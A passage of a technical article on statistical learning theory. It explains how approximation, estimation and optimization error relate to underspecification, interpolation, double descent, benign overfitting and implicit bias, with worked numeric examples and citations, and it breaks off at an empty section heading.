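# Where underspecification fits among approximation, estimation and optimization error

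## What do approximation, estimation and optimization error measure?

Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a rule fitted to a sample of examples will predict new ones, has a standard way to split a trained model's avoidable error into three parts. Approximation error comes from the limits of the set of models the learner can choose from, estimation error from the limits of the sample, and optimization error from an incomplete search for the model that fits the sample best. Underspecification occurs when many models fit the training data about equally well but behave differently on other data. It does not obviously belong to any of the three parts, and whether it needs a separate term depends on what the three measure.

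### Risk, and who can compute it

A learner receives n training examples, each a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct output, such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it, or a child's age and weight. The theory assumes that each pair is an independent draw from a probability distribution P that the learner does not know. A predictor f is a function that takes x and returns a guess f(x), and a loss function measures how bad the guess is. The usual loss for quantities is squared loss, (f(x) − y)². For categories it is often zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

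The population risk R(f) is the expected loss of f on an example drawn from P. People care about this quantity but cannot compute it, because they do not know P. They can compute the empirical risk Rₙ(f), the average loss of f on the n training examples. Empirical risk minimization means choosing a predictor with the lowest possible empirical risk, in the hope that its population risk will also be low.

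A predictor that memorizes the training examples and predicts at random everywhere else has zero empirical risk but is useless on new examples. So the learner chooses only from a hypothesis class H, a set of candidates fixed in advance, such as all straight lines, all decision trees up to a certain depth, or all settings of the weights in a given neural network.

Even a learner with no such restriction and unlimited data would make errors, since two children of the same age can differ in weight. The Bayes risk is the lowest population risk that any function can reach, and a function that reaches it is a Bayes predictor, written f₀ below. The excess risk of a predictor f is R(f) − R(f₀), the part of its risk that a better predictor could have avoided.

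### Splitting the excess risk

Let fₕ be the member of H with the lowest population risk, and fₙ the member with the lowest empirical risk. The learner would like to have fₕ and, if it minimizes exactly, gets fₙ. Add R(fₕ) to the excess risk of fₙ, subtract it again, and group the terms:

R(fₙ) − R(f₀) = [R(fₕ) − R(f₀)] + [R(fₙ) − R(fₕ)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, the extra expected loss from searching only in H. The second is the estimation error, the extra expected loss from minimizing on a finite sample instead of on P. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, trace this split to the work of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s. The split holds for any loss function because it is only arithmetic.

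Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the third term. Finding fₙ exactly can take a great deal of computing, and the empirical risk is in any case only a stand-in for the population risk, so they saw little reason to minimize it with great accuracy. Suppose the algorithm stops early and returns some fₐ whose empirical risk is within a tolerance ρ of the minimum. Adding and subtracting R(fₙ) as well gives:

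R(fₐ) − R(f₀) = [R(fₕ) − R(f₀)] + [R(fₙ) − R(fₕ)] + [R(fₐ) − R(fₙ)]

The last bracket is the optimization error. Bottou and Bousquet average every term over the random draw of the training set, because fₙ and fₐ change with the training set. The approximation error depends only on H and P, so it is the same for every training set.

They also tabulated how each quantity typically moves:

| | Larger class H | More examples n | Looser tolerance ρ |
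|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | falls | no effect | no effect |
| Estimation error | rises | falls | no effect |
| Optimization error | left open | left open | rises |
| Computing time | rises | rises | falls |

*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) fills one of the open cells by noting that, with a fixed computing budget, a larger class can increase the optimization error, because the same amount of computation stops further from the minimum.

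*Excess Risk Decomposition* (Rosenberg, 2018) gives a teaching example with numbers for the first two columns. Points are spread evenly over a square, and 90% of those on one side of the diagonal are orange, compared with 10% on the other, so the Bayes error rate is 0.1. The hypothesis classes are decision trees of increasing depth, which can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. Rosenberg trained trees on 1,024 points and reported the sum of estimation and optimization error, because separating them would require the exact empirical risk minimizer.

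| Depth of tree | Approximation error | Estimation + optimization error | Error rate of the trained tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.144 |
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.148 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.061 | 0.162 |

Depth 4 does best. Deeper trees could in principle trace the diagonal almost perfectly, but 1,024 points are too few to find the right one. With 8,192 points the sum for depth 8 drops from 0.061 to 0.019. (The small dip between depths 3 and 4 is about the size of the measurement noise.)

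Bottou and Bousquet were mainly interested in the third column of the earlier table. When data are scarce and computing time is ample, the learner can make ρ tiny, which leaves only the trade-off between approximation and estimation error. When data are plentiful and time is short, a less precise optimizer can do better by processing more examples. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model using one random example at a time, needs on the order of 1/ρ steps to reach tolerance ρ, while gradient descent on the full sample needs on the order of log(1/ρ). But each stochastic step takes so much less computation that, in their analysis of linear models, stochastic gradient descent reached a given excess risk in less time than the more precise optimizers on large enough problems.

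### How large estimation and optimization error can be

For the sum of these two terms there is a general ceiling. Take a class of linear models with d adjustable parameters and a loss that cannot exceed some fixed value. Bottou and Bousquet show that, on average over training sets,

estimation error + optimization error ≤ C · (√(d/n) + ρ)

where C is a constant. The reasoning starts from a single predictor that someone picks before seeing the data. Its empirical risk is an average of n independent losses, and such an average usually lands within about 1/√n of the true value. But fₙ is a different matter. The learner picked it because its empirical risk was low, and among many candidates some will look good by luck. The way round this is to bound the largest gap between empirical and population risk over the whole class at once, a property known as uniform convergence. The factor √d is the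 price of "at once".

A trick from Shalev-Shwartz's lecture *General Learning Model and Bias-Complexity tradeoff* shows why estimation error depends on d, the number of parameters. A computer stores each parameter in some number of bits b, so the class has at most 2^(db) members. The chance that any given member's empirical risk is off by more than ε shrinks exponentially as n grows. The number of examples needed to make such an error unlikely for every member at once is therefore proportional to the logarithm of the number of members, and so to db. For losses between 0 and 1, by the lecture's formula, (2db + 2 log(2/δ))/ε² examples suffice to bring the risk of fₙ within ε of the lowest in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten parameters of 32 bits each, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 65,000 examples, far more than most ten-parameter problems need.

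Given uniform convergence, the rest of the argument takes four steps:

1. The population risk of fₐ exceeds its empirical risk by at most the largest gap, which is of order √(d/n).
2. The empirical risk of fₐ exceeds that of fₙ by at most ρ, by the stopping rule.
3. The empirical risk of fₙ is no higher than that of fₕ, because fₙ is the minimizer.
4. The empirical risk of fₕ equals its population risk on average, because fₕ does not depend on the sample.

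So R(fₐ) exceeds R(fₕ) by at most the gap plus ρ. Quadrupling the data halves the square-root term, and reducing ρ far below that term barely lowers the bound.

Bottou and Bousquet call this rate pessimistic in many important cases. If fₙ has zero loss on every training example, for instance, the rate improves from √(d/n) to roughly (d/n) · log(n/d). Neither bound is much use when d is larger than n. The square-root bound then typically exceeds the largest possible loss.

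### A regression example with all three terms

Let x be 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let y be x² plus noise, where the noise is +1 or −1 on the toss of a fair coin. Under squared loss the Bayes predictor is x² and the Bayes risk is 1. Let the hypothesis class be the straight lines through the origin, f(x) = wx, so that the learner has one number to find. The best guesses are 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and no such line gives both. The excess risk of slope w is the average of (w − 1)² and (2w − 4)², which simplifies to

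0.4 + 2.5 · (w − 1.8)²

The best slope is 1.8, and the approximation error is 0.4.

Suppose the training sample is (1, 2) and (2, 5), so the noise was +1 both times. Least squares gives w = (1·2 + 2·5)/(1² + 2²) = 2.4, and the estimation error is 2.5 · 0.6² = 0.9. A luckier sample, (1, 2) and (2, 3), would have given a slope of 1.6 and an estimation error of 0.1.

For the optimization error, the learner runs gradient descent on the first sample, starting at w = 0, with a step size that halves the distance to 2.4 at each step.

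| Steps | Slope w | Empirical risk above the minimum | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimization error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.225 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.675 | 0.625 |
| Run to the end | 2.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.3 |

After two steps the optimization error is negative, because the noise had pulled the empirical minimizer past the best slope and stopping early corrected for this. The second step lands exactly on 1.8 only because of the numbers in this example, but Rosenberg points out that optimization error can be negative in general, even though no model can have a lower empirical risk than the minimizer. Stopping early doesn't always help. If the noise had been −1 both times, the minimizer would have been 1.2, and every earlier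 stop would have been worse.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves a much stronger version. Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label. In the paper's setting, the labels are noisy and the model has at least as many effective parameters as examples. If gradient descent never stops, the weights grow to infinity, and so does the excess logistic risk. The excess risk instead goes to zero as the sample grows if gradient descent stops at the right moment. That moment depends on the true parameters, which practitioners don't know, so the theorem describes what ideal tuning could achieve.

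Some authors define optimization error so that it cannot be negative. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the gap in empirical risk, shown in the third column of the table. With this definition, approximation error, optimization error and twice the largest uniform gap add up to an upper bound on the excess risk, whereas Bottou and Bousquet's three terms equal it exactly when added together.

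### When the minimizer is not unique

Bottou and Bousquet assume "for simplicity" that f₀, fₕ and fₙ are well defined and unique, but this does not always hold. In the setting of Wu and colleagues, fₙ does not exist, because the empirical risk approaches zero without reaching it. More often, fₙ is not unique. If the lines in the example have an intercept as well as a slope, and both training inputs are x = 1, then every line that passes through the average of the two outputs at x = 1 minimizes the empirical risk, and these lines can take any value at x = 2. As Brown and Ali remark, two empirical risk minimizers have the same empirical risk but can have different population risks.

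The excess risk of the model that training returned is still a definite number, because R(fₙ) appears in the sum once with each sign and cancels. But the split between estimation and optimization error becomes arbitrary, because it depends on which minimizer is used as the reference point fₙ. Choosing a minimizer with higher risk increases the estimation error and reduces the optimization error by the same amount.

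### Why this is not the bias-variance decomposition

Brown and Ali proved that splitting error into approximation and estimation error is not equivalent to splitting it into bias and variance, although they found numerous texts that treat the two splits as equivalent. Under squared loss, the bias is the excess risk of the average predictor, obtained by averaging the models trained on every possible sample of size n. The variance is how much higher the risk of the individual predictors is, on average, than the risk of the average predictor. Brown and Ali showed that the bias equals the approximation error plus an "estimation bias", which is the risk of the average predictor minus that of fₕ. The variance equals the optimization error plus the rest of the estimation error. The result also holds for a wider family of losses, with a suitable kind of average. The estimation bias can be negative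 because an average of predictors need not belong to the class. For example, averaging two decision trees that each make a single split can give a predictor with two steps, which no single-split tree can match. In one of their experiments with regression trees, the bias reached zero at a depth of about six while the approximation error stayed positive, so a bias of zero does not prove that the class is rich enough.

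In ordinary least squares, the two splits agree. In the example above, a sample with one input of each kind has four equally likely noise patterns. Across these patterns, the fitted slopes average 1.8, the bias is 0.4, and the variance is 0.5, which is also the average estimation error. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, note that as gradient descent on a least-squares problem runs longer, its bias falls and its variance grows, so stopping early leaves more bias and less variance.

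### Realizable problems, misspecified problems and distribution shift

A problem is realizable, or well specified, when the hypothesis class contains the Bayes predictor, which makes the approximation error zero. Otherwise the problem is misspecified, as in the example, where x² is not one of the lines through the origin. Allowing any multiple of x² to be added to each line would make the example realizable, even with the noise.

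Usage of "realizable" varies. Shalev-Shwartz's realizable setting is stricter, with a labelling function inside the class and no noise. Bottou and Bousquet use the word to mean that fₙ has zero loss on every training example, which theorists call interpolation. A large enough network can interpolate even pure noise, so zero training loss is no evidence that the truth lies in the class.

Everything so far has involved a single distribution. In practice, a model learns from a training distribution P and is then used on inputs from a deployment distribution Q. Distribution shift is a difference between P and Q. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts shifts into three kinds. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation of output to input stays the same. In label shift, the frequencies of the outputs change, but the distribution of inputs for each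 output does not. In concept shift, the relation itself changes, so the same input has a different correct output.

All three error terms are differences between values of R, which is an average over P, so changing Q does not affect them. Suppose that in deployment x is always 3, with y still equal to x² plus or minus 1. The best line on P, with slope 1.8, predicts 5.4 when the best prediction is 9. Its excess risk is 12.96 on Q, against 0.4 on P, yet every entry in the gradient-descent table stays the same. A slope of 3 would have zero excess risk on Q, but nothing in the training data favours it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists distribution shift among the questions that approximation, optimization and generalization cannot settle alone.

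If Q replaces P in the three differences, the arithmetic still holds, but the upper bound of order √(d/n) does not. Steps 1 and 4 of the bound's proof switch between the average loss on the sample and the average loss on the distribution, which works only if the sample came from that distribution.

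## What becomes of the three errors when a network fits its training data perfectly?

The √(d/n) bound can fail even when the training and deployment distributions are the same. Many neural networks have more parameters than training examples, and training often continues until they interpolate the data, fitting every example exactly, including the noise. Networks that interpolate often predict new examples well, even though textbooks long treated an exact fit as a warning sign. Textbooks taught that risk on new examples falls and then rises as the hypothesis class grows, and that a model with zero training error is well past the lowest point. Either these networks fall outside the three-way split of error, or the split still holds and only the usual bounds on its terms fail.

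### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same optimizer settings. The runs below used neither data augmentation nor weight decay, two standard methods for reducing overfitting.

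| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

On the true labels, all three networks reached 100% training accuracy. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. When the researchers randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted them all, and test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. The standard regularizers did not account for the good results on true labels, since turning both on raised the small Inception network's test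 accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

If all ten labels in the random-label runs are equally likely whatever the picture shows, every predictor is wrong 90% of the time, including the Bayes predictor. The excess risk is therefore zero, and so are its three parts, the approximation, estimation and optimization errors. But the generalization gap, which is the population risk minus the empirical risk, is 90 percentage points. The usual bound on estimation error depends on this gap, although the gap is not itself one of the three errors.

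### One term at a time

With real labels, the approximation error of a very large network is probably close to zero, but interpolation does not prove it, because approximation error depends on the whole distribution P and not just the sample. Zhang and colleagues show only that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input coordinates. In *Towards an Understanding of Benign Overfitting in Neural Networks*, Li, Zhou and Gretton (2021) expect the error from misspecification to be much smaller than the other parts of the excess risk when parameters outnumber examples. They set it to zero in their analysis, which is a reasonable assumption but not a measured result.

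Optimization error is zero if it is defined as the gap in empirical risk. In Bottou and Bousquet's split, the sizes of the optimization and estimation errors still depend on the choice of fₙ.

In the earlier example, x is 1 or 2 and y is x² plus or minus 1. If the class is now all functions ax + bx², it contains the Bayes predictor x², so the approximation error is zero. Suppose the training sample is the single example (1, 2). Every function with a + b = 2 fits it exactly. If training returns x + x², the fit with the smallest a² + b², the excess risk is 2.5.

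| Minimizer used as fₙ | Estimation error | Optimization error | Excess risk of x + x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| x + x² | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2x² | 8.5 | −6 | 2.5 |

The identity holds in every row. The simplest convention is to use the returned model as fₙ, as in the middle row. Optimization error is then zero by either definition, and estimation error contains all the excess error not caused by the limits of the class. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, instead count tie-breaking between minimizers as part of the optimization problem.

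In this example, the noise at x = 1 adds at least 0.5 to the error of every fit, because half of all future inputs are also 1. With continuous inputs, a training point almost never comes up again. An interpolator can then agree with the Bayes predictor everywhere except in a narrow spike at each noisy example, or it can be wrong everywhere except in narrow spikes at the training examples. A rich enough class contains close approximations to both, so the estimation error can lie almost anywhere between zero and the worst possible value, depending on which empirical risk minimizer is chosen.

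### Where the proof of the bound breaks

The bound relied on uniform convergence, which gives no useful limit on the largest gap for a class that can fit random labels. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of a class's flexibility, is the average agreement between random ±1 labels and the class member that matches them best. Zhang and colleagues infer from their experiments that it is close to 1, its highest possible value, for many networks, which makes the resulting bounds trivial. Bounds based on parameter counts are no better, since √(d/n) is above 5 for the small Inception network.

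If the labels are noisy, more data would not close the gap between an interpolator's empirical risk and its population risk. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that if even the Bayes predictor errs on a share q of examples, an interpolator's population risk is at least q. Its empirical risk is zero, so the gap is at least q however large the sample.

However, an interpolator with a large gap can still have zero estimation error. Suppose q is 0.1, the class contains the Bayes predictor, and an interpolator also has a population risk of 0.1, the lowest possible. Its estimation error is zero, but the proof of the bound adds 0.1 for the gap. The interpolator's empirical risk is about 0.1 lower than the Bayes predictor's, which would cancel the gap, but the proof uses only the fact that it is no higher, so the bound is at least 0.1.

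As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, none of this contradicts the classical theorems, which guarantee a small gap on every possible distribution, but only for classes of limited capacity. A class without that guarantee can still do well on a particular distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) similarly argues that a learner that must succeed on any distribution needs uniform convergence, but that uniform convergence may not explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

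### Counting only the networks that training returns

Perhaps a bound should not take the worst case over the whole class, since training never returns most of its members. After the random-label experiments, many theorists tried to exclude those members, usually by replacing the number of parameters with a norm, which measures how large the weights are or how far they have moved from their starting values.

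Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked such bounds on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained five-layer networks on samples of increasing size n, each time until the network classified 99% of the sample by a wide margin. Test error fell roughly as n^−0.43. Two leading norm-based bounds grew as n^0.68, because the norms grew with the sample. With four times the data, in other words, test error nearly halved while the bounds rose by a factor of about 2.6. (These runs updated the weights after every single example. With larger batches the bounds behaved better.)

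They then proved that in some cases no refinement can help, even if the class contains only the predictors that the algorithm returns on typical samples. In their linear example, each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label of +1 or −1, and a very large number of noise coordinates, which are unrelated to the label. The classifier starts with zero weights and adds each training input to them, reversing the input's sign if its label is −1. On a new input, its output is about 4 in the correct direction. This comes from the signal, because the noise in a new input has almost nothing in common with the noise in the weights. On a training input, the noise matches part of the noise in the weights and adds about 32 more.

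If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input, the signal still contributes 4 in the correct direction, but the noise contributes about 32 in the wrong one, so the classifier gets every reversed input wrong. The reversed sample is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform bound has to hold for all the returned classifiers on all typical samples at once, so it has to hold for some classifier on its own reversed sample. There the classifier's empirical error is 1 and its population error is at most some tiny ε, so the bound cannot be lower than 1 − ε. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern experimentally in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to distinguish two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions.

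The theorem applies to two-sided bounds, which also limit how far empirical risk can exceed population risk. Nagarajan and Kolter add that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

### Double descent

If bounds do not describe how risk depends on the size of the class, we can measure it. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) measured risk past the point where a model starts to interpolate. Their simplest model computes N fixed random features of an image and learns only how to weight them. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST digits. When several weightings fitted equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights).

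As N grew, test risk fell and then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the model first interpolated the training data and had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak, the risk fell below its earlier minimum, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. Belkin and colleagues named this shape the double descent curve.

Adding features cannot raise the approximation error, so the class at the peak still contains predictors as good as the one at the earlier low point. The whole rise in test error between those points is therefore estimation error. The second descent must undo that rise, so estimation error falls there as the class grows, although Bottou and Bousquet's table lists it as increasing for larger classes.

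Belkin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the norm of the weights. At the threshold, essentially one set of weights fits the data, and those weights are huge. With more features, more sets of weights fit, and the smallest has a lower norm. In a demonstration with ten data points on a line, the norm fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother. The second descent therefore depends on the rule for choosing among the minimizers as well as on the function class.

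Two-layer networks trained on 4,000 digits gave a similar curve, with the peak at about 40,000 parameters, the number of examples times the number of categories. By that rule, a network would need about a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet, and Belkin and colleagues conclude that the older U-shaped curve describes many ImageNet models better. The rule may overstate the size needed to classify the training examples correctly, since Zhang and colleagues fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with a far smaller network. Language models that see each text only once do not interpolate either.

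### When fitting noise does no harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a perfect fit to noisy data still predicts almost as well as possible. They studied the interpolator with the smallest norm. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Sort the directions by variance, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and call the first k strong and the rest weak. Up to constant factors, label noise of variance σ² adds

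σ² · (k/n + n/R), where R = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², summed over the weak directions,

to the excess risk. R is an effective number of weak directions. If they all have the same variance it is simply their number, and if a few dominate it is smaller. The theorem also fixes k, as the smallest number for which the variances of the weak directions add up to at least a constant times n times the largest of them.

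In the strong directions, the fit behaves like ordinary regression with k parameters. The rest of the noise goes into the weights of the weak directions, where it has little effect on predictions because new inputs hardly vary there. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 equally weak ones, the two terms in the bracket are 0.01 each. With only 5,000 weak directions, the second term would be 0.2.

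The fit must also preserve the true signal, which requires the total variance, divided by the largest λ, to be small compared with n. The two conditions are hard to meet together, because there must be a great many weak directions but their total variance must be small. For infinite-dimensional data whose variances fall off as k^−α · (ln k)^−β, overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. When the dimension is finite but grows faster than the sample, overfitting is benign for a much wider range of data.

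Most of this theory is about the Euclidean norm, which gradient descent from zero weights minimizes in linear regression. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to other norms and finds that whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data are Gaussian.

### Limits on norms, and exact formulas

For linear predictors with bounded inputs and a norm of at most B, the standard uniform bound is proportional to B/√n, regardless of the number of parameters. Jiao and colleagues review versions for deep networks of any width, under conditions on norm and depth. The norm limit makes the approximation error harder to bound, because theorists must show that networks with small weights can closely approximate the target function. These analyses assume exact minimization of the empirical risk within the norm limit.

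Norm control explains why a very wide network need not have a large estimation error, but it explains less about a network that has fitted noisy labels. If B is too small to fit the noise, the exact minimizer no longer interpolates, and if B is large enough, the gap is at least q, as for every interpolator. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the norm also grows in proportion to √n, which cancels the √n in the denominator.

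*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) avoids this problem for linear regression by taking the worst case only over weights that have a limited norm and fit the sample exactly. This type of restriction rules out the case behind Nagarajan and Kolter's result, in which a classifier is paired with a sample it does not fit. With enough weak directions, the bound on the interpolator's risk approaches the noise level as the sample grows, which is the lowest risk any predictor can achieve.

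In some linear models there is no need for a bound at all. Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, derive the exact excess risk of the minimum-norm fit when the number of parameters d and the number of examples n grow together with a fixed ratio c = d/n. Their inputs have one strong direction, the spike, and equal variance in all others. Suppose that the spike has as much variance as all the other directions combined, that the true relation is linear, and that the label noise has variance 1. With the scale of the signal also set to 1, the formula is

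- c/(1 − c) for c below 1,
- 1/(c − 1) + (1 − 1/c) · (1 − a²) for c above 1,

where a is 1 if the true weights point along the spike and 0 if they are perpendicular to it.

| Parameters per example, c | Excess risk, true weights along the spike | Excess risk, true weights perpendicular to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 10.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

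Both columns show the peak at c = 1 and a descent after it. The error due to noise, 1/(c − 1), vanishes in both as c grows. In the right-hand column the predictions also lose almost all of the signal, because the minimum-norm fit spreads it over so many directions. Theorists call the left-hand outcome benign and the right-hand one tempered, meaning that the excess risk settles at a positive value. In a third outcome, catastrophic overfitting, the excess risk grows without limit. This happens in this model at certain intermediate spike strengths, unless the true weights are perpendicular to the spike.

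A linear model is misspecified if the labels depend on the spike and on the other directions in different proportions, because no linear function of the input is then exactly right. In that case, overfitting is never benign as long as the test data follow the same relation as the training data, and double descent can appear without label noise.

### Wilson's case that older theory was enough

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that none of these facts required new theory, and traces double descent back to at least 1989. Wilson's general remedy is a soft inductive bias: keep a very large class, but prefer some members over others when they fit the data equally well. One example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits simple data with a simple curve and uses the high orders only when the fit requires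 them, so it can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, an older method that weights functions by a prior probability, gave the same results in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partly random labels. It fitted every label, and its accuracy declined gradually as the share of random labels grew.

Wilson's formal argument rests on a bound that charges for the chosen predictor and not for the size of the class. Assign each predictor h in a countable class a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. For zero-one loss, with probability at least 1 − δ,

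R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n )

holds for all h at once. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that if the prior is the same for every member of a finite class, this becomes the textbook bound based on class size. A prior that favours short descriptions makes log(1/P(h)) roughly the compressed length of the network in bits, times 0.69.

With 32 bits per parameter and 50,000 training examples, the second term for the small Inception network is about 19 under a uniform prior, but it would be about 0.24 for a network of the same size that compressed to 8,000 bits. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a model with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

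The bound also differs between real and random labels. Most random labellings of 50,000 images in ten categories take about 166,000 bits to write down, so the description of a network that reproduces one cannot be much shorter. The second term is then above 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, which is correct for a network that is wrong on 90% of new images. Rademacher complexity, by contrast, is the same for real and random labels.

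Noisy labels are harder to handle. If 10% of the labels are wrong, recording which ones and what they were changed to takes about 0.79 bits per image, and an interpolating network has to contain that information. The total number of bits grows in proportion to n, so the second term stays at about 0.52 or higher however much data there is, while the best predictor errs on only 10% of examples. Nagarajan and Kolter likewise found that PAC-Bayes bounds, which extend this approach to distributions over predictors, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

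The disagreement is partly about what "benign overfitting" means. Wilson uses it for a model that can fit noise but generalizes well on structured data, and the bound covers that case. Bartlett and colleagues use it for a model that has fit noisy labels and still predicts almost optimally, which the bound cannot show.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the appeal to simplicity. A description's length depends on its language, and they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single model to good prediction in the way that capacity does for a class. The bound holds for any prior, but it is small only if some predictor with high prior probability fits the data, which is an assumption about the world. Wilson would reply with empirical evidence, citing work in which large networks and real-world data both lean towards short descriptions. The objection seems right if the bound is meant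 as an explanation, but the bound is still valid as a certificate. Anyone can compress a trained network and compute a valid limit on its risk on P without knowing why training found a compressible one.

### Splitting the error without a unique minimizer

The three-way split still applies to interpolating networks, even though the standard bounds do not. Some versions of the split do not need fₙ. In one that Jiao and colleagues describe, the theorist constructs a network that approximates the target and uses it as the reference point. The proof compares the trained network directly with this one, so the number of minimizers does not matter. So far, the guarantee covers only a special architecture, made of many small networks side by side, trained with a modified form of gradient descent.

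Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2024), in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, compare the trained network with an ideal one, trained in the same way for the same time t but on the whole distribution P instead of the sample. Their approximation error is the distance between the ideal network and the Bayes predictor, and their estimation error is the distance between the ideal and real networks. They bound both errors without uniform convergence, so the bounds don't get worse as parameters are added. They prove that, with enough examples, input dimensions and hidden units, the training loss and excess risk are both arbitrarily small at some time in training, even with noisy labels. The proof requires inputs spread evenly over a sphere and a network so wide that its weights hardly move during training. Park and colleagues agree with the common criticism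 that such a network learns no meaningful features.

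## What decides which of the well-fitting networks training returns?

Most theorems on benign overfitting concern the fit with the smallest norm, although nothing in the training data singles it out. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to return some well-fitting models and not others, even though no one specified that preference. In linear models, theorists can prove which fit this tendency leads to. For deep networks, they disagree about whether it comes mostly from the optimizer or from the architecture, the fixed formula that turns a network's weights into a function.

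### Gradient descent in linear regression

Take a linear model that predicts w·x and has more weights than training examples, so that many choices of w fit exactly. Gradient descent starts from w = 0. The proof that it returns the fit with the smallest norm takes three steps:

1. The gradient of the squared loss on example i is 2(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, a multiple of the input xᵢ. Every update is therefore a combination of training inputs, and so is w at every moment of training.
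2. With a small enough step size, gradient descent converges to an exact fit ŵ. Let v be any other exact fit. Since v·xᵢ = yᵢ = ŵ·xᵢ, the difference v − ŵ is perpendicular to every training input, and hence to ŵ, which is a combination of them.
3. By Pythagoras, ‖v‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v − ŵ‖², so v has the larger norm.

The same argument shows that gradient descent from any other starting point returns the exact fit closest to that point. This also holds when training updates on one example at a time, if it converges, because each update is still a multiple of an input. The order of the data therefore doesn't affect the final fit.

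The proof depends on where the algorithm starts and in which directions it moves, and changing either changes which solution training returns. In the earlier example, the functions have the form ax + bx² and the truth is x² plus noise. If the only training example is (2, 5), every function that fits it exactly has 2a + 4b = 5. Suppose also that x is always 3 in deployment, where the best prediction is 9.

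| Training procedure | a | b | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from a = b = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Gradient descent from a = 3, b = 0 | 2.9 | −0.2 | 6.9 |
| Sign descent from a = b = 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 10 |
| Greedy coordinate descent from a = b = 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 11.25 |
| Gradient descent on a = p² − q², b = r² − s² | 0.01 | 1.24 | 11.2 |

Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. It is a simplified relative of Adam, a standard optimizer for large networks. Greedy coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient. All five procedures reach zero training loss.

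In the last row, the optimizer is ordinary gradient descent and the model can still express every function ax + bx². p, q, r and s all start at 0.01, so the initial function is zero, as in the first row. But under the new formula, each weight grows at a rate that depends on its current size, so b, which has the larger gradient, increasingly outgrows a. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues proved in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020) that in models of this type, very small starting values lead to the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, and very large ones lead to the minimum-norm fit.

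### The widest margin in classification

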